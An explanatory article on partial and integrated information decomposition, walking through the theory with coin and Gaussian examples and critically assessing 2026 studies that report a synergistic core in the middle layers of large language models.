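# Synergy and redundancy across the layers of large language models

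## What synergy and redundancy mean, and what is claimed about language models

Synergy and redundancy are terms from information theory for how two sources carry information about a third thing. The information is redundant if either source alone provides it, and synergistic if only the two together provide it. Neuroscientists use the distinction to study how brain regions share and combine information. In 2026 two research groups applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Both reported that components in the middle of a network interact mostly synergistically, while components near its input and output interact mostly redundantly.

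### From token to prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace a token through this process in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

The model first converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It is the only channel between layers, so layer 20 can get information from layer 5 only because layer 5 added it to the stream.

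A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. When the model processes "it" in the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from every token so far. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. A head with large weights on "chicken" and "road" moves information about both words into the position of "it". The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with its own learned parameters. The heads run in parallel, so none receives the output of another head in the same layer while the model processes a given token.

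The second part is the MLP block, which Jurafsky and Martin call the feedforward layer. It works on each token position separately and contains the layer's neurons (2,048 in the original design). A mixture-of-experts model has several MLP blocks, called experts, in a layer. A small routing network picks a few of them for each token.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Each generated token can therefore serve as a time step. A researcher can record a component's output at each step and treat the recordings as a time series, as a neuroscientist would treat a brain scan.

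For each component at each token, both groups record only the L2 norm (the length) of the output vector. The resulting activation series tracks the size of a head's output at each step but not its direction, so a head that moves information about "chicken" and one that moves information about "road" could in principle produce the same series.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ whose outcomes have probabilities $p(x)$, it is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. If the outcomes are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain.

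Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells you only that the result is even. This reduces your uncertainty from 2.58 bits (six outcomes) to 1.58 bits (three outcomes), so the hint provides 1 bit of information. (Natural logarithms give nats instead of bits; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. It detects every kind of statistical dependence, including kinds that a correlation coefficient misses, but a high value does not imply that one variable causes the other.

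The source can also be a pair of variables. $I(A,B;T)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ together carry about a target $T$, and it can differ from the sum of what each carries alone.

### Two coins, three targets

Williams and Beer (2010) started from that mismatch in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. They proposed partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the joint information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Their three introductory cases can be described with coins. In the first row of the table, the second coin is set to always show the same face as the first; in the other two rows, the coins are independent.

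| Target | First coin alone | Second coin alone | Both coins | Kind of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The face that both coins show | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The face of the first coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to the first coin |
| Whether the two coins differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The last row is the exclusive-OR function. If one coin shows heads, the chance that the coins differ is still 50%. One coin alone therefore gives no information about whether they differ, but both together determine the answer.

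Simple subtraction cannot reliably separate redundancy from synergy, because the two can cancel. In the coin cases, the two single-coin columns add up to 2, 1 and 0 bits, while the joint total is always 1 bit, so a surplus would indicate redundancy and a shortfall synergy. An older quantity called interaction information works roughly this way, and Williams and Beer object that it confounds the two. For example, suppose each source holds two coins, one that always matches its counterpart in the other source and one that is independent. The target records the matching face and whether the independent coins differ. Each source alone gives 1 bit and together they give 2, so the subtraction gives zero, even though the target contains one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

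Separating synergy from redundancy requires a definition of redundancy, and information theorists have not settled on one. A fourth target, whether both coins show heads, has an entropy of 0.81 bits. One coin alone provides 0.31 bits about it, because tails rules the event out while heads leaves even odds. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values, 0.31 bits here, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) apply a stricter definition of synergy to the same target, counting only information that can be disclosed without revealing anything about either coin on its own. The best such disclosure is whether the coins differ, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy. A synergy score therefore always depends on the chosen definition, even for two coins whose behaviour is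 completely known.

The table also suggests a reason to expect synergistic parts of a system to be fragile. If one coin is covered, the other still gives the answer in the first row, but in the third row all information about the answer is lost. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a tradeoff: redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy lets a system of a given size encode more but can fail when a single element does.

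### What the two groups report

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) first made the claim about language models in January 2026, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They claim that trained models have a synergistic core, a group of components mostly in the middle layers whose interactions are high in synergy relative to redundancy, and that the early and late layers form a redundant periphery. They say this arrangement resembles the human brain, where earlier work led by Andrea Luppi, a co-author of the paper, found synergy concentrated in regions associated with complex cognition and redundancy in sensory and motor areas. Finally, they report that disabling the core changes a model's behaviour more, and reduces its accuracy more, than disabling other components.

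Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored attention heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They also suggest that synergistic processing is "a fundamental property of intelligence", which goes well beyond the four parts above.

The second group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), posted its paper in March 2026 and later revised it and retitled it *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. In the current version, they report the same pattern for attention heads, mainly in a Qwen3 model answering school mathematics questions, and likewise find that removing high-scoring heads does more damage. They call the synergy measure a "composition score" and the redundancy measure a "preservation score", and they state that they are not arguing for any biological equivalence between language models and brains.

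The two papers are not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues cite the January paper as an inspiration and use the same norm-based recordings and two information quantities. The papers' agreement is decent evidence that the pattern recurs in other models and on other prompts. It is weaker evidence for either group's interpretation of the pattern, because a flaw in the shared measure would affect both results.

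In the coin examples the target was a separate fact about the world, but in these studies the sources are the current activations of two heads and the target is the activations of the same two heads one token later. The studies use integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which extends PID to systems that change over time. They measure persistent synergy, which is information that only the pair jointly carries at one step and still only jointly carries at the next. A high score means that two heads' output sizes jointly predict their own near future. It does not directly show that the heads combine information about the question the model is answering, or about the next word. "Interact" is also a statistical term here, so two heads in the same layer can score as interacting even if neither feeds into the other at that step.

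### A test for "more than the sum of its parts"

AI researchers often say that a system is more than the sum of its parts, but they mean different things by it. Riedl and Rosas collect examples. In work on the internals of neural networks, "synergy" may refer to interaction effects between attention heads; in work on teams of AI agents, to a gain over what independent agents achieve; and in work on people using AI, to effects of prompting or learning. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them.

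They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This differs from the "emergent abilities" that some researchers attribute to larger models, which can be an artefact of how a benchmark is scored. Under this definition, a team that outperforms each of its members does not necessarily show emergence, because it may only be pooling facts that different members hold, and pooled unique information is not synergy.

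Even two coin flips meet this criterion, because together they provide one bit of synergistic information about whether they differ. Meeting it therefore cannot by itself be a sign of intelligence. More synergy is also not always better. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents tried to match a hidden total. Each agent proposed a number, and the agents learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but their interaction did. The researcher must also choose the parts, target, time step and redundancy rule, and Riedl and Rosas accept that this limits any claim built on the theory.

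Other researchers are already building on the synergistic core in language models. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, cites it alongside findings that the brain's synergistic core loses its capacity to integrate information under anaesthesia. If the core in language models turned out to be a by-product of the measurement, the paper would lose that part of its case.

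Riedl and Rosas sort the evidence into five ascending levels: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and making predictions from it. They use the synergistic core as a worked example, and Rosas is a co-author of the January paper, so the assessment is not independent. They count the pairwise scores as detection, the middle-layer pattern as location and the removal of heads as causal identification. They also count a retraining experiment as control; in it, updating the more synergistic heads improved a model more than updating the others. For prediction, the highest level, they list only conjectures, such as that a model trained to reason step by step should show less synergy per token than its base model.

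The scores can show where a statistic is high, and snapshots from training can show whether learning produced that pattern. A comparison with brain recordings can show that two systems look alike under the same analysis, but the likeness might come from a common principle or from the analysis itself. Removing heads is the only one of these methods that tests whether the model depends on them, but it does not show why. Middle-layer heads could matter because of their position, regardless of their synergy. Separating the two explanations would require a depth-matched control, which is a set of heads from the same layers with lower synergy scores. Both research groups instead compare the synergistic heads with randomly chosen heads and with the most redundant heads, which are mostly in other layers.

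## Theory: splitting information between two components over time

To calculate a synergy score for a pair of attention heads, the analyst first decides how much of the information counts as redundant, then does a series of subtractions between mutual informations. Most disagreement about the scores comes from the decision about redundancy.

### Three equations, four unknowns

Let $A$ and $B$ be two sources and $T$ a target. PID requires the parts to add up to the mutual informations that contain them:

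$$\begin{aligned} I(A;T) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A \\ I(B;T) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_B \\ I(A,B;T) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A + \text{Un}_B + \text{Syn} \end{aligned}$$

A researcher can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns. The equations have infinitely many solutions until someone fixes one of the parts. That part is usually redundancy, and synergy then follows:

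$$\text{Syn} = I(A,B;T) - I(A;T) - I(B;T) + \text{Red}$$

Redundancy has a plus sign because subtracting both single-source terms removes it twice. A rule that gives a higher redundancy therefore gives a higher synergy by the same amount. In the earlier example, where the target is whether two fair coins both show heads, the synergy is 0.19 bits plus the redundancy.

The common rule applied to that target earlier is called minimum mutual information (MMI). It sets

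$$\text{Red}_{\text{MMI}} = \min\{I(A;T),\ I(B;T)\}.$$

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, credit this rule to Adam Barrett, who designed it for variables with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Riedl and Rosas note that in more general settings it is still an upper bound on redundancy, because if redundancy were any higher, the weaker source's unique information would be negative. By the equation above, MMI also gives the largest synergy possible without making any part negative. That synergy equals $I(A,B;T)$ minus the larger of the two single-source values, which is the information the pair provides beyond what the stronger source provides alone.

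Williams and Beer's original rule, $I_{\min}$, compares the sources separately for each outcome $t$ of the target and then averages:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_t p(t)\,\min\{I(A;T{=}t),\ I(B;T{=}t)\}$$

Here $I(A;T{=}t)$ is the average information that $A$ provides when the outcome is $t$. Taking the minimum before averaging can only lower the result, so $I_{\min}$ never exceeds MMI.

The gap between MMI and $I_{\min}$ can be large. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, with equal chances. Source $A$ reveals whether it is under the first cup, and source $B$ whether it is under the second. Each source alone provides 0.92 bits and the two together provide 1.58, so MMI gives 0.92 bits of redundancy and 0.67 of synergy. $I_{\min}$ takes the minimum separately for each position of the ball. If the ball is under the first cup, $A$ identifies the cup (1.58 bits) and $B$ only rules out the second cup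 (0.58 bits), so the minimum is 0.58. The other two positions also give 0.58, so $I_{\min}$ gives 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 of synergy, half the synergy under MMI.

Published accounts differ on which rule the January study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues print the $I_{\min}$ formula in their Methods, but Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI. MMI is much more likely, partly because Rosas is an author of both papers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also say that they ran the ΦID software of Pedro Mediano and co-authors, and Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) adopt MMI in the main paper on that framework, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. $I_{\min}$ also needs a target with separate outcomes to sum over. Applying it to output norms would mean sorting them into bins first, and the Methods describe no such step.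 The settings in the study's analysis code would show which rule it used.

### Adding the next time step

Now let $A$ and $B$ be the current activations of two heads, and $A'$ and $B'$ their activations one token later. The lagged mutual information

$$I(A,B;\,A',B')$$

is everything that the pair's present reveals about its next state. PID could treat $(A',B')$ as a single target. That would separate information coming from $A$, from $B$, from either or from both together, but it would not show where the information goes. ΦID therefore makes the same four-way split on both sides. Information can be redundant, unique to $A$, unique to $B$ or synergistic now, and it can be in any of those four states at the next step. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts, called atoms, which Mediano and colleagues write with arrows. Red → Syn, for example, is information that is redundant now and synergistic one step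 later.

The first step in calculating the atoms is to work out how much information is accessible in each of 16 ways. The rows of this table give the part of the present an observer can see, and the columns give the part of the next state the observer wants to predict. "Either" means information that both components carry individually. The entries follow the MMI rule.

| | Either next | $A'$ | $B'$ | Both next |
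| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Either now** | smallest of $I(A;A')$, $I(A;B')$, $I(B;A')$, $I(B;B')$ | smaller of $I(A;A')$, $I(B;A')$ | smaller of $I(A;B')$, $I(B;B')$ | smaller of $I(A;A',B')$, $I(B;A',B')$ |
| **$A$** | smaller of $I(A;A')$, $I(A;B')$ | $I(A;A')$ | $I(A;B')$ | $I(A;A',B')$ |
| **$B$** | smaller of $I(B;A')$, $I(B;B')$ | $I(B;A')$ | $I(B;B')$ | $I(B;A',B')$ |
| **Both now** | smaller of $I(A,B;A')$, $I(A,B;B')$ | $I(A,B;A')$ | $I(A,B;B')$ | $I(A,B;A',B')$ |

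Nine cells are ordinary mutual informations. Six more have "either" on one side only, and an ordinary PID redundancy function gives their values. PID has no rule for the top-left cell, which has "either" on both sides, so Mediano and colleagues count 15 equations for 16 unknowns. A double-redundancy function supplies the last equation. The MMI version takes the smallest of the four mutual informations between one component now and one component at the next step.

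The second step, Möbius inversion, turns these overlapping amounts into separate atoms. On each side, "either" is lowest in the ordering, "both" is highest, and the single components lie in between. One cell is below another if it is no higher on either side. The atom for a cell is its accessible information minus all the atoms below it. For example, $I(A;A')$ has three atoms below it:

$$I(A;A') = (\text{Red}\to\text{Red}) + (\text{Red}\to\text{Un}_A) + (\text{Un}_A\to\text{Red}) + (\text{Un}_A\to\text{Un}_A)$$

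Once the first three are known, subtraction gives the fourth.

No cell ranks below the top-left one, so persistent redundancy (Red → Red) is the value in that cell. Under MMI it equals the weakest of the four one-to-one links, so a pair scores high only if each head predicts both its own next value and the other's. Persistent synergy (Syn → Syn), the atom for the bottom-right cell, is the lagged mutual information minus the other 15 atoms. This equals the sum of the table's four corner cells and four central cells, minus the sum of the remaining eight.

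### What the atoms mean

Mediano and colleagues group the atoms into six kinds. Storage is information that stays in the same form, including persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. In copying (Un → Red), information unique to one component becomes available from both. Erasure (Red → Un) is the reverse. In transfer (Un$_A$ → Un$_B$), information moves from one component to the other. They use "downward causation" for synergy that turns into unique or redundant information, and "upward causation" for the opposite change.

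Although some atoms have causal names, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier preprint, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, that atoms calculated from passive observations describe predictive ability. Interpreting them as effects of one component on another requires interventions and further assumptions. Recordings of a model generating text are passive observations in this sense.

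Three toy systems from the 2025 paper show what the finer split adds. Each has two binary components.

- In the first, $B'$ copies $A$ and everything else is random.
- In the second, $A'$ records whether $A$ and $B$ differ, and $B'$ is random.
- In the third, the components take random values, except that they differ at the next step exactly when they differ now.

An older measure of integration takes the information the pair has about its joint future and subtracts the information each component has about its own future. It equals 1 bit for all three systems. ΦID classifies that bit as transfer in the first system, Syn → Un$_A$ in the second and persistent synergy in the third.

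Both language-model groups keep only two of the 16 atoms, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy. A head that passed its information cleanly to another head would produce transfer, which neither score counts. (In their Methods, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write the copying atom the wrong way round, as Red → Un, but the slip does not affect their scores.)

The framework also assumes that a system's next state depends only on its current state. Two heads in a large model do not satisfy this, because their next outputs depend on the whole text so far and on many other components. The calculation still works, but it ignores any information in their current state about tokens after the next one. A third component that drives both heads can also create a dependence between them.

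### Two systems with known answers

Suppose first that two components always hold the same random bit and keep it at the next step. The current value of either component determines the next value of both, so all nine mutual informations are 1 bit, and so are all 16 cells of the table. The top-left cell gives a persistent redundancy of 1 bit. The recipe for persistent synergy gives 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

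The scores would not change if both components flipped at every step, because each would still predict the next state perfectly. A "persistent" bit is therefore one that stays predictable, even if its value changes.

The second case is the third toy system above, where only the parity (whether the two components differ) persists. Neither component alone predicts anything about the next state. Together, they predict whether the next two values will differ, but not either value on its own. Eight of the nine mutual informations are therefore 0, and the one between the pair's present and next states is 1 bit. Only the bottom-right cell of the table is nonzero, so persistent synergy is 1 bit and persistent redundancy is 0.

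This case is the best argument for the measure. According to the 2021 preprint by Mediano and colleagues, standard measures of storage in single components and of transfer between them are both zero here, even though the system clearly has a pattern.

### From coins to continuous recordings

Activation series contain continuous values. The usual shortcut for such data is to treat the variables as jointly Gaussian, because their mutual information then depends only on correlations. For two variables with correlation $\rho$, it is

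$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

in nats. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83. If two variables jointly predict a third, $\rho^2$ becomes the share of the third variable's variance that a linear regression on both explains. A related formula with covariance matrices covers the case of a pair predicting a pair. All 16 atoms then follow from just six correlations, those among $A$, $B$, $A'$ and $B'$.

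This shortcut has a serious limitation: correlations capture only linear relationships. In the parity system all six correlations are zero, so a Gaussian calculation would give a persistent synergy of zero, even though that system is the best example of persistent synergy.

In a Gaussian system, two sources can produce synergy simply by adding, without anything like the exclusive-OR function. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent sources and independent noise, all with equal variance. Each source alone explains a third of the target's variance and provides 0.20 nats of information about it, while the two together explain two thirds and provide 0.55 nats. MMI then gives 0.20 nats of redundancy and 0.35 nats of synergy. A high synergy score from a Gaussian analysis is therefore not evidence that two components combine information in a way that addition could not.

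### The dispute over redundancy

The oldest objection to rules like MMI is that they can assign redundancy to sources that have nothing in common, as in the last example. Liardi and colleagues trace this objection to a critique of $I_{\min}$ by Malte Harder and co-authors. If two independent coins are flipped and the target records both faces, it seems natural to say that each coin provides 1 bit of unique information, because each reveals only its own face. $I_{\min}$ and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy instead. Harder and co-authors objected that $I_{\min}$ compares how much information the sources provide without considering whether it is the same information.

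The objection matters more for ΦID than for most uses of PID, because in ΦID the target always consists of the next states of the two sources. Consider two components that never interact, each of which holds its own random bit and keeps it. The table of accessible information, in bits, is:

| | Either next | $A'$ | $B'$ | Both next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Either now** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
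| **$A$** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **$B$** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Both now** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The corners add up to 4, the centre to 2 and the remaining cells to 4, so persistent synergy is 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 bits. This is twice the score of the parity system and equals all of the lagged mutual information, even though the two components are unrelated. Four of the other atoms are −1 bit, which has no obvious meaning. For two unrelated Gaussian series that each have a correlation of 0.5 with their own previous value, the same arithmetic gives a persistent synergy of 0.29 nats, exactly the sum of each series' mutual information with its own future.

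In a language model, two heads could therefore get a high score under MMI because their output sizes each change predictably from token to token, even if they do so independently. Experiments would have to show whether this explains the middle-layer pattern, but because it is possible, a raw score can't be read as a direct measurement of integration.

One argument for redundancy between independent sources, explained by Liardi and colleagues, is that an information measure should not depend on how outcomes are labelled. If the four results of the two coin flips are renamed W, X, Y and Z, the target no longer has a "first face" and a "second face". When the result is W, the first coin might rule out Y and Z while the second rules out X and Z. Both rule out Z, so they share some information. But this argument does not imply that they share a full bit. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial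 Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a measure based on shared exclusions gives 0.415 bits for the two coins.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on the best one. Part of the reason is mathematical: several properties that seem reasonable cannot all hold at once. Matthias and colleagues prove this for three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

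- **Non-negativity.** No part is less than zero.
- **The chain rule.** Redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about the first part plus redundancy about the second part once the first is known.
- **Re-encoding invariance.** Relabelling outcomes, or listing the parts of the target in another order, changes nothing.

The proof uses only two fair coins. The target has two parts, the face of the first coin and whether the coins differ. The face is taken first. The second coin carries no information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once the face is known, the first coin adds no information, so the redundancy about whether the coins differ is also 0, and the total is 0.

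When the parts are taken in the opposite order, the first term is again 0, because neither coin alone shows whether the two differ. But once that is known, either coin is enough to work out the face of the first, so both provide the same full bit and the total is 1 bit. The target is the same in both calculations, so the order of its parts should not change the total. No measure can therefore have all three properties, though any two are compatible.

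With two sources and one target, MMI satisfies non-negativity and re-encoding invariance, so it must violate the chain rule. By the theorem, any other definition must also violate at least one of these three properties.

A second theorem from Matthias and colleagues strengthens an earlier result about three or more sources. With that many sources, no measure can be non-negative, invariant under re-encoding, and also assign zero redundancy to the independent coins in the two-coin case above. With only two sources, at least one known measure satisfies all three conditions. Both theorems use discrete variables, and a measure restricted to continuous data, or to some narrower class of systems, might still avoid the conflict.

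The usual reply is that the measures often agree in practice. For two Gaussian sources and a single one-dimensional target, Liardi and colleagues report that MMI gives the same decomposition as $I_{\min}$ and two other well-known measures. In their 2021 preprint, Mediano and colleagues ran their numerical examples with a different rule, common change in surprisal (CCS), which assigns zero redundancy to two independent coins. They found that all their results also held under MMI.

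This reply is reasonable but not sufficient for the language-model studies. The Gaussian agreement covers one-dimensional targets, whereas the target in ΦID is a pair of next states. Agreement in the 2021 examples also does not guarantee agreement for attention heads. Riedl and Rosas themselves recommend robustness tests and mention that the experiment with groups of ten agents used both $I_{\min}$ and MMI. For the synergistic core, they cite robustness across heads and experts, but not across redundancy rules.

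Some researchers have derived ΦID in other ways. *Decomposing past and future* extends the idea of shared exclusions to two targets. More recently, in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (2026), Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano start from synergy instead of redundancy and call the usual choice of a redundancy rule arbitrary. Mediano also co-wrote the original ΦID papers and the January study.

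For one target, their method builds two simplified versions of the data. In the first, the target depends directly only on $A$, and in the second only on $B$. The method then finds the blend of the two closest to the real data. Synergy is the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two targets, the method blends four simplified versions, each without one of the links between a component now and a component at the next step. The remaining divergence is persistent synergy, and the other 15 atoms follow from it and the corresponding three-variable synergies.

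Liardi and colleagues tested this version on systems with known answers. Like MMI, it gives only persistent synergy when parity persists, and only persistent redundancy when all components share one alternating bit. But when two components each depend only on their own past, it gives only unique information, whereas MMI gives 2 bits of persistent synergy. It also works on Gaussian data. Rescoring the attention heads this way would directly test whether the middle-layer pattern depends on MMI.

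### Why the studies use pairs, and what pairs miss

Both language-model studies score two components at a time because the number of atoms grows rapidly with the number of sources. PID has 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. ΦID squares these numbers, so it has 16 atoms for two components, 324 for three and more than 57 million for five. Riedl and Rosas call the full PID intractable for six or more sources. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, which is a large but manageable number of small calculations.

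Pairwise scores miss any synergy that needs three or more components. Suppose three heads are each randomly on or off, and only their parity (whether an odd number are on) persists from one step to the next. Together, the three heads provide 1 bit of information about their next state. Any two provide none, so every pair scores zero. A model could therefore have a great deal of higher-order synergy that a pairwise map would not show.

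Pairwise scores can also make information look harder to access than it is. If the parity of two heads persists and a third head stores that parity, the first two still score 1 bit of persistent synergy, even though the same bit can be read from the third head alone. Averaging a head's scores over all its partners shows how common pairwise synergy is around that head, but not whether the model also holds the same information elsewhere in a simpler form.

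Decomposing larger groups raises problems beyond the amount of computation. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems that have identical atoms but different total mutual information, so the standard atoms cannot always add up to the correct total. Riedl and Rosas list several compromises, such as decomposing all triplets and combining the results, or using O-information, which measures the net balance of synergy and redundancy in a group of any size. Decomposing triplets would detect the three-head parity, but 1,000 heads form about 166 million triplets. O-information takes less computation, but synergy and redundancy can cancel out in it.

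## Observation: synergy and redundancy measured layer by layer

The evidence for a synergistic core begins with recordings of a model generating ordinary text. Both research groups use the recordings to score every attention head, then plot the scores against depth.

### From sixty prompts to one score per head

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The categories, in what the researchers consider increasing order of cognitive complexity, are correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and emotional situations. For example, the model has to correct "He go to school every day" in one grammar prompt and invent a sport for Mars in one imaginative prompt.

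The model generates a 100-token response to each prompt. The corrected sentence has only six words, so most of that response must be other text. The published profiles average over all six categories, so they do not show whether grammar and storytelling produce different patterns.

At every generated token, the researchers record the L2 norm of each head's output, which is affected by both how focused the head's attention is and how long the value vectors it reads are. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the output is as long as that token's value vector. If it instead divides its weight equally among four tokens whose value vectors have that same length but are at right angles to one another, the output is half as long.

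The norm is also measured before the model multiplies the head's output by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. This matrix can lengthen or shorten the vector, so a head with a large recorded norm does not necessarily make a large contribution. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and suggest that future work use measures that account for direction.

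They also note that a transformer has no single natural time axis. They use one time step per generated token, so when a head in layer 5 passes information to a head in layer 20 while the model processes one token, both recordings fall in the same time step. ΦID measures information about the next step, so it does not detect this transfer as it happens.

ΦID gives a persistent synergy and a persistent redundancy for every pair of heads, which the researchers average over time and prompts. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 8 heads, so it has 272 heads and 36,856 pairs. If the software handles each prompt separately, that comes to about 2.2 million decompositions for one fairly small model. The remaining steps are simple arithmetic:

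1. For each head, average the persistent synergy over all pairs that include it, and do the same for persistent redundancy.
2. Rank all heads in the model by each average.
3. Subtract each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. The result is its synergy-redundancy rank.
4. Average this number over the heads in each layer to get the layer profile.
5. Rescale the profile so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Rescale depth in the same way, so that models of different sizes fit on one plot.

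In the first step, 97% of the pairs averaged for each head in Gemma 3 4B cross layers, because a head has 7 partners in its own layer and 264 in other layers. A middle layer's high score could therefore come mostly from pairs that join its heads to early or late heads, so the score does not show that heads within the layer interact synergistically with one another.

### A toy model with six heads

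Suppose a model has three layers with two heads each. Head 2a has a persistent synergy of 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 nats with the other five heads, an average of 0.06. The table gives invented averages for all six heads, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).

| Head | Average synergy (nats) | Average redundancy (nats) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Rank difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
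| 1a | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 1b | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2a | 0.06 | 0.10 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2b | 0.05 | 0.12 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3a | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3b | 0.03 | 0.35 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

Every head in the table has more redundancy than synergy, including both heads in the middle layer. But the layer means are −3, 4 and −1, which rescale to 0, 1 and 0.29. Plotted against depth, these values form an inverted U that makes the middle layer look synergistic.

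The rank differences add up to zero in any model because both columns of ranks contain the same numbers. Unless every difference is zero, some heads will therefore come out as "synergistic" and others as "redundant". Adding a nat of synergy to every head would not change any rank. The ranks therefore support only a relative reading of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' claim that synergistic processing dominates the middle layers: heads there rank higher on synergy than on redundancy, compared with other heads in the same model.

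An inverted U can appear without more synergy in the middle layers. Suppose the redundancy values stay the same, but the two heads in layer 1 have synergy ranks 1 and 6, those in layer 2 have 2 and 5, and those in layer 3 have 3 and 4. Every layer then has an average synergy rank of 3.5. The layer means of the rank difference are −1, 2 and −1, which is still an inverted U, but one caused entirely by low redundancy in the middle layer.

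Rescaling also removes the height of the curve. Each model gets a profile that runs from 0 to 1, whether its layers differ slightly or greatly. Comparing these profiles across models can show that the peaks lie at similar depths, but not that the models have similar amounts of synergy or equally distinct cores.

### The profiles in four model families

With this procedure, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found an inverted U in all four model families, using heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat. They plot the profiles but do not report peak depths or a statistical test of the shape.

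The best part of this evidence is that the pattern recurs across model families. Four companies trained these models separately, so a peak in the middle layers of all of them is unlikely to be chance. Riedl and Rosas also treat the agreement between heads and experts as a sign that the core is a general property of trained transformers, not an artefact of one architecture. But the comparison is narrower than this suggests, because the study includes only one mixture-of-experts model, and such a model is still a transformer in which only the MLP blocks differ.

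Unlike heads, which produce an output at every token, most experts are idle at any one token, and the Methods do not specify what value an idle expert receives. If the value is zero, an expert's activation series mostly shows when the router chose it, and a high score for two experts could reflect routing patterns more than the experts' computations. The series would also consist mostly of zeros with occasional large values, which a Gaussian calculation would describe poorly.

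For Gemma 3 4B only, the paper includes separate heatmaps of synergy and redundancy for all pairs of heads, which could in principle show whether the middle layers have high synergy, low redundancy or both. However, the colour scale appears to show percentiles, so these maps don't give amounts in nats either. Layer averages of raw synergy and raw redundancy would show this for every model.

### A second study, with more irregular profiles

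Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) first posted their study as *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*. The revised version specifies the estimator and covers five main models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B.

The recordings come from ten questions in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", and the model always picks the most probable next token until it finishes or reaches a length limit. The researchers then apply ΦID to all pairs of heads, with a lag of one token, a Gaussian estimator and MMI redundancy.

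Zhang and colleagues also standardise each activation series so that heads do not score higher just because their outputs are large. With a Gaussian estimator this step should make no difference, because correlations do not depend on scale. They exclude pairs with fewer than five time steps, but five steps contain only four transitions, and estimating the joint distribution of four variables requires at least five transitions. This probably matters little in practice, because solutions to GSM8K problems normally have far more tokens.

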